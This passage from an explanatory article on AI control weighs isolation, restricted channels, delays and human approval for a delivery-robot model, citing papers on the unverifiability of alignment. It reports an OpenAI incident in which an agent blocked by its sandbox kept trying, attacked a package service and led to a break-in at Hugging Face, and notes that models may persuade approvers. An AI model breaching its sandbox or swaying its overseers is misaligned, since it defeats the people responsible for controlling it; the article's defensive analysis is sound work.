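*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) restates the trade-off, arguing that no method for verifying a highly capable AI can at once be always correct, recognise every safe system and finish in a reasonable time. Whether a system is safe is decidable for any one fixed machine, because real computers are finite, but the answer could take far too long to calculate. The paper treats isolation and command checking as methods that give up generality, speed or exactness; a conservative rule,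 for example, gives up exactness.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a guarantee of alignment into the AI's design, including a requirement that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps. A kernel can also impose a time limit from outside. But even a program that stops on time may send a harmful message before it stops.

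### What it costs to restrict a channel

*On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". A model is useful only if it can affect something outside its boundary, so the builder has to decide which channels are worth the risk.

Isolation is still valuable as one layer of protection because it leaves the other layers less to check. A monitor can concentrate on a request queue and eight status codes instead of covering every device and connection that the robot's model could otherwise use. OpenAI concluded from the incident that each security goal needs several independent controls. Two controls that each miss one attack in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if the same flaw defeats both.

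The builder can also restrict the channels themselves, but each restriction makes the robot less useful or more expensive to run.

| Restriction | Example on the robot | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer channels | The model downloads nothing while the robot is on the pavement | Maps stay out of date until the robot returns |
| Narrower services | The update server offers a fixed set of maps that the model can only read | Staff have to choose, check and update the maps |
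| Delay | The billing program waits a day, so the customer can report a missing parcel | The operator gets its money later |
| Human approval | A person confirms each payment for repairs | Wages, waiting time and mistaken approvals |

OpenAI used the first two restrictions after the incident. It removed the package service from its research sandboxes and initially blocked all their outbound network access. High-risk tests can now use only a service that supplies stored copies of internet content, and only for specific work. OpenAI also stopped the test involved, shut down all work with that family of internal models, and didn't automatically allow lower-risk security tests to resume.

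Closing a channel can have another drawback if the model's task depends on it. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, but its sandbox blocked access to them. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked the package service. A builder who closes a channel should therefore remove the tasks that need it, or let the model report, without penalty, that a task is impossible.

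A delay helps only if someone acts during it. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert on June 27 and the first break-in at Hugging Face. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for. Delay is also useless for commands such as braking, which must take effect immediately.

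Human approval works only for rare actions. A person who spends 20 seconds on each request can handle 180 an hour, so approving one robot's 36,000 motion requests an hour would take 200 people. Approving two payments a day for each of 500 robots would take one person about five and a half hours a day. Because models can be persuasive, that person should decide from evidence the model can't write or alter, such as the workshop's receipt, and not from the model's explanation alone. For some outputs, such as a new bridge design, there may be no such evidence until engineers have redone much of the work.
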